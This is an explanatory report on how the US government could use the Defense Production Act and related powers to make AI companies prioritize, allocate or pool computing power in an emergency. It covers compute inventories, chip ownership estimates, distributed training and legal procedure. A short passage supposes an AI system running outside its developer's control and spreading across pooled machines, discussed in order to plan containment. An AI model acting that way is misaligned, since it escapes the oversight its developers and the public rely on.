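# Compelling AI Companies to Pool Computing Power in a National Emergency: Legal Powers, Methods, Precedents and Risks

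## What it means to compel AI companies to pool compute

Compelling AI companies to pool compute means using the law to put their computing power to public use, usually in a war or another national emergency. A government might order a company to run official work before its other work, share data centers with its competitors, or, in the most extreme case, hand over its facilities. In the United States, the discussion centers on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct and support private industry for national defense. No government has publicly forced AI companies to combine their computing power, but lawyers and forecasters have written about the possibility for several years. In 2026, American officials threatened to use the DPA against an AI company in a dispute over a different issue.

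### Compute, and who controls it

Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. It includes the chips, the data centers that house them, and their power and networks. The most important chips are accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which perform enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. To be useful in an emergency, an accelerator needs a building with cooling and a large supply of electricity. For most serious work, it also needs fast connections to thousands of other accelerators.

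AI companies use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. This takes thousands of accelerators weeks or months, and they exchange results so often that they work best on one site or a few closely linked ones. Inference means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. One request seldom depends on another, so a company can spread inference over data centers in different states. A government that wants more compute therefore has to specify whether it is for training or inference, because ten scattered data centers may work very well for inference but badly for one big training run.

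The companies also differ in what they can contribute. Nvidia designs and sells AI chips, so an order to Nvidia can redirect chips it has yet to deliver but not those it has already delivered. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft operate data centers and rent out time on the machines. Frontier developers, which train models at or near the highest current level of capability, often rent computing power from cloud providers. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its Claude models largely on chips in data centers that Amazon and Google operate. Google designs chips, rents them to others and trains its own Gemini models.

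Suppose a developer rents 100,000 accelerators from a cloud provider under a five-year contract. An order to the developer covers only its contractual right to use the machines. An order to the cloud provider covers the machines themselves, but it may take them away from the developer or from other customers in the same data center, such as a hospital or bank. If the cloud provider leases its building and bought the chips with borrowed money, a landlord and a lender also have claims. An order to "take the compute of company X" is therefore too vague to carry out without specifying who must comply and what they must hand over.

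### Six measures in rising order of intrusion

People use "pooling" loosely for almost any forced sharing. From here on, it has a narrower meaning: several companies put their compute to a common use while remaining separate. Pooling in this sense is in the middle of a range of six measures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Measure | What the company gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access | Its choice of which customer comes first | A cloud provider must run the Defense Department's analysis of satellite images before any commercial job. |
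| Allocation | Its choice of how to divide its capacity among users | Every large cloud provider must reserve a fifth of its accelerators for military users and power companies. |
| Shared pool | Sole control of part of its capacity | Three cloud providers must connect some of their accelerators to one scheduling system, which assigns jobs for a common project. |
| Transfer to one lead developer | The use of its compute | Two trailing developers must give up their data-center contracts so that the leading developer can train a larger model. |
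| Merger | Its separate existence | Two frontier developers must bring their staff, models and data centers under one owner and one management. |
| Government takeover | Control of its property, and perhaps ownership | A federal agency takes possession of a data center and appoints its own manager to run it. |

The measures are ordered by the kind of control the company loses, but a milder measure can do more harm if it is larger or lasts longer. A two-year allocation of nine-tenths of a provider's capacity would probably hurt the provider more than a two-week takeover of one building. The lines between neighboring measures are also less firm than a table suggests. A government that "allocates" all of a cloud provider's accelerators to a single developer has in effect carried out a transfer, and because the law treats allocation and transfer differently, the provider would have good reason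 to contest the label in court.

Unlike the measures below it in the table, a shared pool lets each participant keep its model weights, research secrets and staff, and return to its own business afterwards. That is much harder after a merger. Companies may also agree to a pool without being ordered to, although an agreement made while an official holds a compulsory power in reserve is not voluntary in the everyday sense.

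### Four emergencies and what each would need

**In a war**, the armed forces would mainly need inference, running models to sort intelligence, plan supply routes, translate intercepted messages and help operate or defend networks. The demand would come from many offices at once and last as long as the fighting. Priority access would cover much of it as long as the country's data centers kept working. If attacks damaged them, or if fighting near Taiwan cut off the supply of new chips, the government would face a real shortage and might have to ration compute. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report on protecting AI infrastructure, treats uninterrupted access to compute as a national security priority because federal agencies and the military are rapidly building AI systems into their work.

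In **a large AI-enabled cyberattack**, an attacker might use AI to find and exploit weaknesses in power grids, hospitals and banks faster than people could repair them. Defenders would need capable models to search their own software for the same weaknesses, write repairs and comb through intrusion records. This work would come in a burst of days or weeks and divide into many separate tasks, so it is well suited to priority access or a shared pool. Access to the best models might matter more than the number of chips, because a utility with a thousand idle chips would gain little without a good model to run on them.

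**A race with a rival state.** The government would fear that another country was about to build a much more capable AI system and gain a lasting military advantage from it. The usual proposal is a faster domestic project, which would require long training runs and many experiments under one technical direction. This emergency therefore pushes more strongly than the others toward a transfer of compute to one developer or a merger. The evidence is also likely to be poorest here, because the government would be acting on an estimate of what a rival's laboratory could do in a year or two, whereas a war or a power failure is plain to see.

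The legal literature has so far focused mostly on war and on an AI race between nations. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Baker (2021) argued that the government should use its power to allocate resources only in a situation such as an armed conflict or another nation's "AI breakout creating decisive security advantage".

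**If an AI system is acting outside its developer's control**, officials may first need to reduce the compute in use. They would want to find where copies of the system were running, cut those machines off from the network, and switch them off or suspend their jobs. They might then want capacity for investigation and repair. Pooling could do harm, because a system with access to one company's machines might reach the others through the pool's connections. A legal power to make companies perform work is also poorly suited to making them stop. The power to allocate compute arguably includes the power to allocate none to a dangerous system, but no court has ruled on that reading.

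Officials might not be able to tell these emergencies apart at first. Suppose a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and it took a week to trace them to their operator. An official responding on the fifth day would not know which kind of emergency it was. If a hostile group was behind the attack, defenders might need more machines, but if a developer had lost control of its own system, some machines would have to be shut down.

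A job suspended by mistake can usually be restarted, but extra capacity given to the wrong system may let that system spread, which is harder to correct. This is a reason to prepare a way to stop particular jobs before preparing any plan to add capacity.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). According to Bell's history of the act, *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, the first version gave the president broad powers to set priorities among contracts, allocate materials, requisition equipment and supplies, expand factories, and control wages and prices. Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that presidents used these powers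 most heavily between 1950 and 1953.

Only three of the Defense Production Act's original seven titles survive. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act* notes that the requisition power is gone, along with the controls on wages, prices and credit. A government that wanted to seize a data center, the sixth measure in the table, would therefore need to find authority elsewhere, despite the act's reputation as a law for "commandeering" industry. Most of what remains is temporary, and the latest extension runs only to December 11, 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A*.

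Title I contains the compulsory powers. The president may require a company to accept and prioritize certain contracts or orders, and may allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary for national defense. The drafters had steel and tanks in mind, but the wording fits compute fairly well, since accelerators are materials, cloud computing is a service and a data center is a facility. Baker suggested that the government might use Title I to secure chips or to put its own needs first in the cloud during a crisis, and that a separate provision on energy supplies might help it route electricity to data centers. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the president can use it to put a developer's machines to work on a defense order, but not to make its engineers stay and run them.

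The two mildest of the six measures use Title I powers, and the government has far more experience with the first, priority ratings, than with the second, allocation. According to Baker, the Defense Department attaches priority ratings to about 300,000 contracts a year, while the executive branch appears not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from a standing arrangement to call on civilian aircraft.

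Title III lets the government use loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies, rather than orders, to expand the supply of something the country lacks. President Trump invoked it for oil production and refining on October 22, 2026, as Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported. For compute, Title III could support chip factories or power plants, but these take years to build, so it would help the country prepare for a crisis but do little in the first month of one.

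Several of Title VII's general provisions bear on pooling. The title defines the act's terms, lets the government demand information from companies, and sets out a procedure for competitors to make government-sponsored agreements with some protection from antitrust law. It also lets the government build a reserve of industry executives whom it can call into service. The government could use the information power to find out how much compute exists, and use the agreements to combine some of it with the companies' consent.

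All of this depends on the meaning of "national defense", which covers energy production, homeland security and space as well as the armed forces. ASPR's *The Defense Production Act*, a page from the federal office for health emergencies, explains that Congress has widened the term over the years to include emergency preparedness and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Presidents have used this broad definition in the California energy crisis, Hurricane Maria in 2017, the COVID-19 pandemic and the baby formula shortage of 2022, among other cases, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). A serious cyberattack on the power grid would easily fit the definition. An AI race would probably fit too, because of its military side.

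The act does not require a declared war or a declared national emergency. To issue an order under Title I, the president need only deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". He must make further findings to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would add an emergency requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the bill as limiting Title I to national emergencies and natural disasters that the president has declared and public health emergencies that the health secretary has determined. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) may do less, because it adds the new condition only to the sentence about controlling general distribution and so would leave ordinary priority orders unchanged. A House committee approved the bill 41 to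 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

People have different fears about the act. Schadlow, in a paper for the Hudson Institute, repeats former senator Phil Gramm's description of it as "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Baker, by contrast, worried that a president might hesitate to use the allocation power when it was really needed, because it is so broad on paper and has been tried so little.

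When Baker wrote in April 2021, he wanted Congress and industry to settle the act's meaning before a crisis, and he named the allocation of electricity, cloud storage and computational capacity as a point on which he would want clarity. He did not urge the government to use the act's full powers on AI. The act was first used on AI in 2023, when President Biden's executive order relied on the information power in Title VII, only to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. Trump repealed the order at the start of his second term. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a fictional but detailed forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the American government uses the act to move the compute of trailing companies to the leading one. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the act in a dispute over limits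 on military use of its models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the Defense Production Act* (2026), took him to mean Title I and called the step from Title VII "an enormous escalation". In November the *Washington Post* reported that Pentagon leaders had discussed using the act to put pressure on Nvidia's board over the choice of its chief executive; the Pentagon replied that the discussions "never happened" (Cook, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, 2026). Neither dispute was about pooling compute. The threat to Anthropic and the one reported against Nvidia are closer to another of Baker's points, that the government can use such a power as leverage without invoking it.

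## Counting the compute and finding out what can be combined

A government that wants companies to pool compute first needs an inventory of which company has which accelerators, where they are, who rents them and what work they are doing. The United States has never published one. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that works them out from company accounts, analysts' estimates, building permits and satellite images. They leave little doubt that American companies hold enough compute for a very large pool. Whether machines in different companies could do useful work together is harder to determine and depends mostly on the job.

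### What officials can ask

Section 705 of the DPA, in Title VII, lets officials require reports, subpoena records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, uses this power for industrial-base surveys, which are compulsory questionnaires about an industry that matters to defense. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company the size of Amazon, but the prison term could worry its managers.

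Congress also required officials to keep confidential information in the answers to themselves unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. This protection matters to companies because a list of a cloud provider's sites, tenants and spare capacity would be valuable to its competitors and to anyone planning an attack.

Besides reports on training runs and safety tests, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. A cluster counted if it was in a single data center, had internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform more than 1e20 operations per second (a 1 followed by 20 zeros). Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the accelerator that the industry uses as a yardstick, if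 they calculate with 8-bit numbers, or about 100,000 with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise but slower to process.

These reports would have left two gaps for anyone planning a pool. Companies did not have to report sites below the size threshold, however many they had. Microsoft's SAT14 site, which Epoch AI estimated at the equivalent of about 45,000 H100s in March 2026, would have fallen just below the threshold even on the lower reading. The order also covered each site's location and size, but not its tenants, contracts or current work. An official could have known that a building in Texas held 200,000 chips but not that hospitals depended on a tenth of them.

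In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring the reports every quarter. Companies would have had to report any training run above 1e26 operations and any cluster above the same 1e20 threshold with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, including those planned for the next six months. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

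Trump's revocation removed the instruction to collect the reports, but section 705 stayed in force. The Commerce Department could still send a compulsory survey to the dozen or so companies that hold most of the compute, without new legislation or a permanent reporting system. A bigger problem is that section 705 will lapse in December with the act's other temporary parts unless Congress extends them. If it lapses, officials would have to rely on voluntary answers, the government's own cloud contracts, export-license files and whatever they could learn from power companies.

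A survey for pooling would need to go well beyond the 2023 questions. For each site, officials would want to know the number and models of chips, the speed of the links to other sites, who has the right to use the machines and until when, what software they run, and how much of the work could stop within a day or a week without endangering anyone. The last answer would be the easiest for a company to distort, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe all their work as essential.

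Officials could partly check companies' answers against their electricity use. OpenAI has disclosed that the power capacity of its computing fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts those figures into numbers of chips. Officials with access to meter readings could do the same for a company whose answers looked incomplete. The method is rough because a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, and the conversion also depends on how new the chips are.

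### Who owns the accelerators, and who uses them

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of ownership at the end of 2025, rounded.

| Owner | H100-equivalents owned | Main chips |
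|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Mostly its own TPUs |
| Microsoft | Just under 3.5 million | Mostly Nvidia |
| Amazon | About 2.5 million | Nvidia and its own Trainium |
| Meta | About 2.3 million | Nvidia and AMD |
| Oracle | Just over 1 million | Mostly Nvidia |
| All Chinese companies together | About 1 million | Huawei and Nvidia |
| World total | About 20 million | Over 60 percent Nvidia |

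The first five companies are the "hyperscalers", the largest builders of data centers. Their combined share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. In principle, the US government could therefore reach most of the world's AI compute by contacting five American companies. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent, although Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) excludes smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad.

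These numbers are uncertain. Chip buyers seldom disclose what they bought, so the estimates start from the sellers' revenue. Nvidia, for instance, has said that its largest cloud customers account for roughly half of its data-center revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes dividing that half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. For Oracle's 2024 purchases, Epoch had only one research firm's estimate. Even for Google's TPUs, the interval runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. A compulsory survey could replace most of this guesswork with delivery records.

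The world total also includes chips that have been sold but not yet installed. CoreWeave, a cloud provider, said in 2025 that its hardware took about three months to install. If installation took that long everywhere, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If it took six months, the figure drops to about 12 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A planner who used sales figures could therefore overestimate the working supply by two-thirds.

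Compute use is distributed quite differently from ownership. The next table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used by five leading developers in December 2025, including compute for research, training and serving customers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
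| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's own fleet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Mostly Meta's own fleet |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own data centers |

Adding the two tables would count many machines twice, because most of OpenAI's compute is also in the Microsoft and Oracle rows of the first table. The rows of the second table overlap less. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says the DeepMind figure excludes the compute Google rents to others, including Anthropic. The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, or three and a half times what OpenAI alone used.

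That sum is well under half of the world's working supply, so a pool made up only of trailing AI developers' machines would leave out most of it. Much of the other capacity belongs to the same parent companies. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents, of which DeepMind used perhaps 1.6 million. The rest served Google Cloud's customers, the search engine and the systems that choose advertisements and videos. Third-party estimates for mid-2025 suggest that Meta's computing power was split about evenly between frontier AI and such recommendation systems. In an emergency, a government could probably suspend part of the ad-ranking work with less harm than closing a developer's service to businesses would cause, although the companies would lose a great deal of money.

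Leasing also complicates the inventory. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, but in 2026 it agreed to rent the entire facility, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Anthropic also took part of the neighboring Colossus 2, and Epoch AI put the price of the whole arrangement at up to $15 billion a year. Developers have therefore already transferred a large amount of compute by ordinary contract. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again. An inventory that listed only one company for each of these machines would often list the wrong one.

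Some of the computing power that American companies own or use is abroad. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not track location, but its list of large sites includes examples. Oracle has a site on the Indonesian island of Batam, with about 84,000 H100-equivalents in spring 2026. At Sines in Portugal, Nscale owns the machines and Microsoft uses them. In the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 is building a site for OpenAI that Epoch AI projects at 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by the start of 2028. G42 is also listed alongside Anthropic as a user of the Lake Mariner site in New York State. The list gives neither an owner nor a user for a Malaysian site with about 280,000 H100-equivalents. A survey would have to record the owner, the user and the country separately, because they determine which orders might work.

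An inventory of compute goes out of date quickly, so one taken in January would be a poor basis for an order in October. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Google's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 976,000 H100-equivalents. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped about 2 million, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The ranking of developers may have changed too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that same quarter, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the growth in its spending at a factor of four a year, compared with three for OpenAI.

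### Why separate clusters do not simply add up

Even if the survey is complete and accurate, a pool of two million H100-equivalents may not do the work of two million. For a single training run, the main obstacle is the network.

Developers usually speed up training by giving copies of the model to different groups of chips. Each group processes different text and calculates how every weight in the model should change. The groups then average their results and update their copies so that they all match again. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, and in the standard method no group can begin the next step until the slowest group has finished and the results have crossed the network.

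Invented but plausible numbers illustrate the difficulty. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, produces two terabytes of results per step. If two sites share a very fast link of one terabit per second, each exchange takes 16 seconds. If the calculation takes 20 seconds, the machines could spend almost half their time waiting. Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending early results while the chips work on later ones, and they can compress the data. A link ten times faster would cut the exchange to 1.6 seconds, but few competing companies have such links between their data centers, and laying new fiber takes longer than most emergencies would allow.

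The other remedy is to exchange results less often. If the two sites in this example compared their work only every hundred steps, they would wait 16 seconds in every 2,000, which is less than one percent. But their copies of the model would diverge between exchanges, and averaging them may undo part of what each has learned. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method of this kind called DiLoCo, and in 2025 a Google team reported that it still worked well on test models with up to 10 billion weights. That is encouraging, but the largest models are probably far bigger, and the method could fail at untested scales.

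Large developers have already trained important models in more than one data center. Google reported in 2025 that it had trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, spread over multiple data centers, with all the groups exchanging results at every step. OpenAI said the same year that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its new Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, about 1,000 kilometers apart, with dedicated fiber so they could work on the same training jobs. By April 2026 the two sites had about 370,000 and 450,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI, so together they were larger than any single site at the time.

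These results weaken the old assumption that a big training run must fit in one building. They are less convincing as evidence that an emergency pool would work, because Google and OpenAI each controlled their own code and could choose the machines, and Microsoft designed its two sites to work together from the start. A pool of three competitors would begin with networks that nobody designed to connect and security teams that have spent years keeping the other companies out.

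Differences between chips are the next difficulty. Software for Nvidia's GPUs does not run unchanged on TPUs or on Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers have to rewrite the most heavily used parts, check that the model gives the same results and then tune the code until it runs fast. For a new type of chip this could take months, and few people know how to do it. Using mixed hardware is still possible. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis of which companies train on which chips, lists Amazon's Nova Pro as trained with both Trainium and Nvidia hardware. Anthropic rents Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips in large numbers. A government short of time would do better to start with models that already run on several kinds of chip than to order a company to port one that does not.

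The common unit, the H100-equivalent, leaves out some of these differences. It measures only the speed of arithmetic, but chips also differ in how much data they can hold, how fast they can fetch it and how reliable their software is. Epoch AI cautions that one H100-equivalent from an AMD chip may be more or less useful than one from a TPU, depending on the task, and that the conversion is most accurate for training. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to autumn 2026, compute capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 on the usual measure, but capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6. A pool that officials sized for one purpose could therefore be too small or too large for the other by a factor of nearly two.

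The inventory also has to cover the work the machines are already doing. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving its roughly one billion users. On that split, about 870,000 H100-equivalents were answering requests. Many of those requests were no doubt trivial, but some came from hospitals, software companies and government offices. Cloud providers have thousands of customers whose work they cannot see in detail. The inventory has to identify all these users before a government can rank them under the law of [allocation orders](#).

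### Work that spreads easily

Inference avoids most of these difficulties, because only the chips that run the same copy of a model need fast links between them. If one copy occupies 16 H100-equivalents, a million H100-equivalents can run 62,500 copies, and it matters little whether the chips are in one building or forty. The model's owner must send the weights to every site, which takes hours at most over a good connection. After that, each site only has to receive requests and return answers. Differences between chips also matter less, because each site can use the version of the software that suits its machines.

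Separate experiments are almost as easy to divide. The long run that produces a finished model is only the last stage of development. In Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu report that most of the spending goes to other work, including experiments at various scales, the production of synthetic data (text that a model writes for another model to learn from), and training models that the company never releases. A project could send a hundred medium-sized experiments to a hundred clusters and compare the results afterwards. The COVID-19 supercomputing consortium of 2020 similarly assigned separate research projects to separate machines.

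Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes, is somewhere in between. Generating the attempts can take most of the compute, and scattered sites can do that independently as long as they regularly receive an updated copy of the model. In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on machines in different parts of the world. The model was small by frontier standards, but this division of labor would suit a pool better than ordinary training does.

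The technical case for pooling is therefore fairly good in a cyberattack or a war, and weakest in a race to train one much larger model.

### Three companies and one pool

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the losses from combining. Companies A, B and C hold 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8 million H100-equivalents. After setting aside what they need for essential services, they can release 50, 40 and 30 percent:

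- A releases 1.0 million.
- B releases 0.48 million.
- C releases 0.24 million.

The total is 1.72 million H100-equivalents, less than half of the 4.0 million that the three companies hold. Suppose the government wants one large training run, and slow links, mixed chips and waiting reduce the combined machines' effective computing power to 70 percent. The pool then provides 1.2 million H100-equivalents, compared with 1.0 million if A works alone without those losses.

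Training compute is the number of chips, times the useful operations each performs per second, times the number of seconds. An H100 can perform about 1e15 16-bit operations per second, and in practice a training run might get 40 percent of that, or 4e14. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the pool delivers about 3.7e27 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. Company A alone delivers 3.1e27. Both are several times larger than the biggest training run in Epoch AI's records, Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP.

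So the government has brought in two more companies, with 720,000 additional H100-equivalents between them, and gained 20 percent. The result changes a good deal with the share of value that survives:

| Value kept after combining | Pool, in effective H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Compared with A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1.72 million | 5.3e27 | 72 percent more |
| 90 percent | 1.55 million | 4.8e27 | 55 percent more |
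| 70 percent | 1.20 million | 3.7e27 | 20 percent more |
| 58 percent | 1.00 million | 3.1e27 | No gain |
| 50 percent | 0.86 million | 2.7e27 | 14 percent less |

The break-even point is 1.0 divided by 1.72, or about 58 percent. Below that, A would do better to refuse the help. Nobody knows which row would describe a real pool of competitors, since no competitors have tried pooling.

The 20 percent gain disappears if connecting the three companies takes more than about 15 of the 90 days and A's machines sit idle in the meantime. A sensible plan would let A start alone and add the others when they are ready, if the training code allows it.

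The third company, C, may not be worth including. Suppose A and B use the same chips and keep 80 percent of their combined value, which gives 1.18 million H100-equivalents. If C uses different chips and adding it lowers the share kept to 70 percent, the total rises only to 1.20 million. The government would have taken 240,000 H100-equivalents from C to gain about 20,000. It would do better to leave C out of the training run and give it experiments or requests to handle.

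If the government instead wants the same three companies to run many copies of a model, the pool might keep 95 percent of its value, or 1.63 million H100-equivalents, which is 63 percent more than A could offer alone. Before issuing any order, officials could test this on a few thousand chips from each company for a few days. The measured losses would be more useful than any advance estimate.

### How large a national project could become

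Berg and Ho (2025) give the most detailed public estimate of the upper end in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They imagined the US government starting a project that consolidates private compute and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They concluded that the project could do a training run of 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about 500 times that used for Grok 3, the largest known run when they wrote.

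They reached the figure in two ways. The first starts from the Apollo program's peak share of the economy, 0.8 percent, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80 percent going to hardware, chips that deliver 30 percent more computing power per dollar each year, and a 100-day run in which the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed. The result is 1.2e29 FLOP. The second starts from Nvidia's sales to American companies. If those sales continue to grow and nearly all the chips go to one project, that project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which they estimate could perform around 3e29 FLOP.

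The obvious obstacle was electricity, but Berg and Ho thought a determined government could get enough. They calculated that the project would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and pointed out that companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the DPA to have its equipment orders filled first. They also assumed the act would let it requisition power from nearby plants, but the act no longer allows requisition.

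Another reason the power figure looks optimistic is that it works out at about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, while OpenAI's fleet had about 1,100 watts of capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. At OpenAI's ratio, 27 million H100-equivalents would need almost 30 gigawatts. The average will fall because newer chips use less power for the same work, but a pool made from existing fleets would include many older machines.

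Berg and Ho acknowledged several other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might both start the project and cut off its supply of chips. Very large runs need smaller trial runs first, which are hard to speed up with money. A surge in demand would raise prices. They also estimated that consolidation without any extra spending would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. The more recent figures for the five developers suggest a factor of about three and a half if the government combines only their own compute, and more if it also takes capacity from the rest of Google, Meta and the cloud companies.

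Growth since then has made the 27 million figure less remarkable. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If these additions keep growing at that rate, the world total will rise from 20 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 to roughly 50 million by the end of 2026. If the five hyperscalers keep their 70 percent share, they will own about 35 million of these, a year before the date Berg and Ho considered. Part of the difference arises because Berg and Ho counted Nvidia chips and left out Google's TPUs.

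Training runs have also been growing, by a factor of five a year on Epoch AI's long-term trend. At that rate, the largest run would grow from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025 to about 3e28 by the end of 2027. A run of 2e29 would still be about seven times larger.

But a 2e29 FLOP run would need nearly all of those chips to itself, and an emergency pool would not get that many. Suppose the hyperscalers released 43 percent of their 35 million H100-equivalents, the same share as the three companies in the example, and the combined machines kept 70 percent of their computing power. The pool would then have the equivalent of about 10.5 million H100s. Running for 100 days on the same technical assumptions as Berg and Ho's, it would deliver about 7e28 FLOP, roughly a third of 2e29. This estimate is generous because it includes chips not yet installed and chips in other countries.

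## Ordering priority service and allocating compute

Once officials know who holds the machines, they can use two powers in Title I of the DPA to get work done on them. A rated order requires one company to accept a government job, with limited exceptions, and perform it before its unrated work. An allocation order divides a scarce supply among users, and officials can issue one before anyone has placed an order for that supply. Pooling computing power from several companies would probably require allocation, which the government has much less experience using.

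### From the president to a contracting officer

The president holds the Title I powers but seldom uses them personally. In Executive Order 13603 of 2012, President Obama delegated them to six departments by type of resource: food to Agriculture, medical supplies to Health and Human Services, civil transport to Transportation, water to Defense, energy to Energy, and everything else to Commerce. Commerce's share includes chips, cloud computing and data centers. Its rules, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, are in Part 700 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

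A data center also needs electricity, which is outside Commerce's share of the authority. In 2026 President Trump changed that division of authority again so that the Interior and Energy departments can each use certain energy powers independently, according to a local news report, *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026). In early December, Interior issued its own rules for rated orders and allocation orders, largely adopting the Energy Department's (Headwaters Wire, *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures*, 2026). An order for computing time would therefore come from a different department, under different rules, than an order for the electricity it requires.

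Before anyone can use the powers, a senior official must determine in writing that the program is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Under the 2012 order, the defense secretary makes this determination for military programs, the energy secretary for energy programs, and the homeland security secretary for nearly everything else. The determination covers a whole program, so officials do not repeat it for each purchase. A project to sort military intelligence could probably use an existing determination. An emergency effort to repair the software of banks and hospitals might need a new one from the homeland security secretary.

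Commerce has authorized the Defense Department and a few other agencies to put ratings on their own contracts, so their contracting officers can send a rated order without asking Commerce first. A rated order looks much like any other purchase order, with four additions: a rating, a delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), the signature of an authorized person, and a statement that the order is for national defense and that the Commerce rules apply.

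In a typical rating, DO-A7, DO is the ordinary level of priority and A7 stands for the Defense Department's electronic and communications equipment. The higher level, DX, is for a short list of programs that the defense secretary or deputy secretary has personally approved. DX orders take precedence over DO orders, and both take precedence over unrated work.

### What the provider must do

Suppose the Defense Department sends a cloud provider a DO order for 50,000 H100-equivalents for 60 days, starting in four weeks, to search military software for weaknesses. The provider has 15 working days to accept or reject the order in writing, or 10 if it is a DX order. If the order is for emergency preparedness, the agency can shorten the time to 12 hours when a disaster is imminent and to six hours when it has already happened. The shorter deadlines would suit a large cyberattack, but a provider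 could hardly work out in six hours which customers it would have to cut off.

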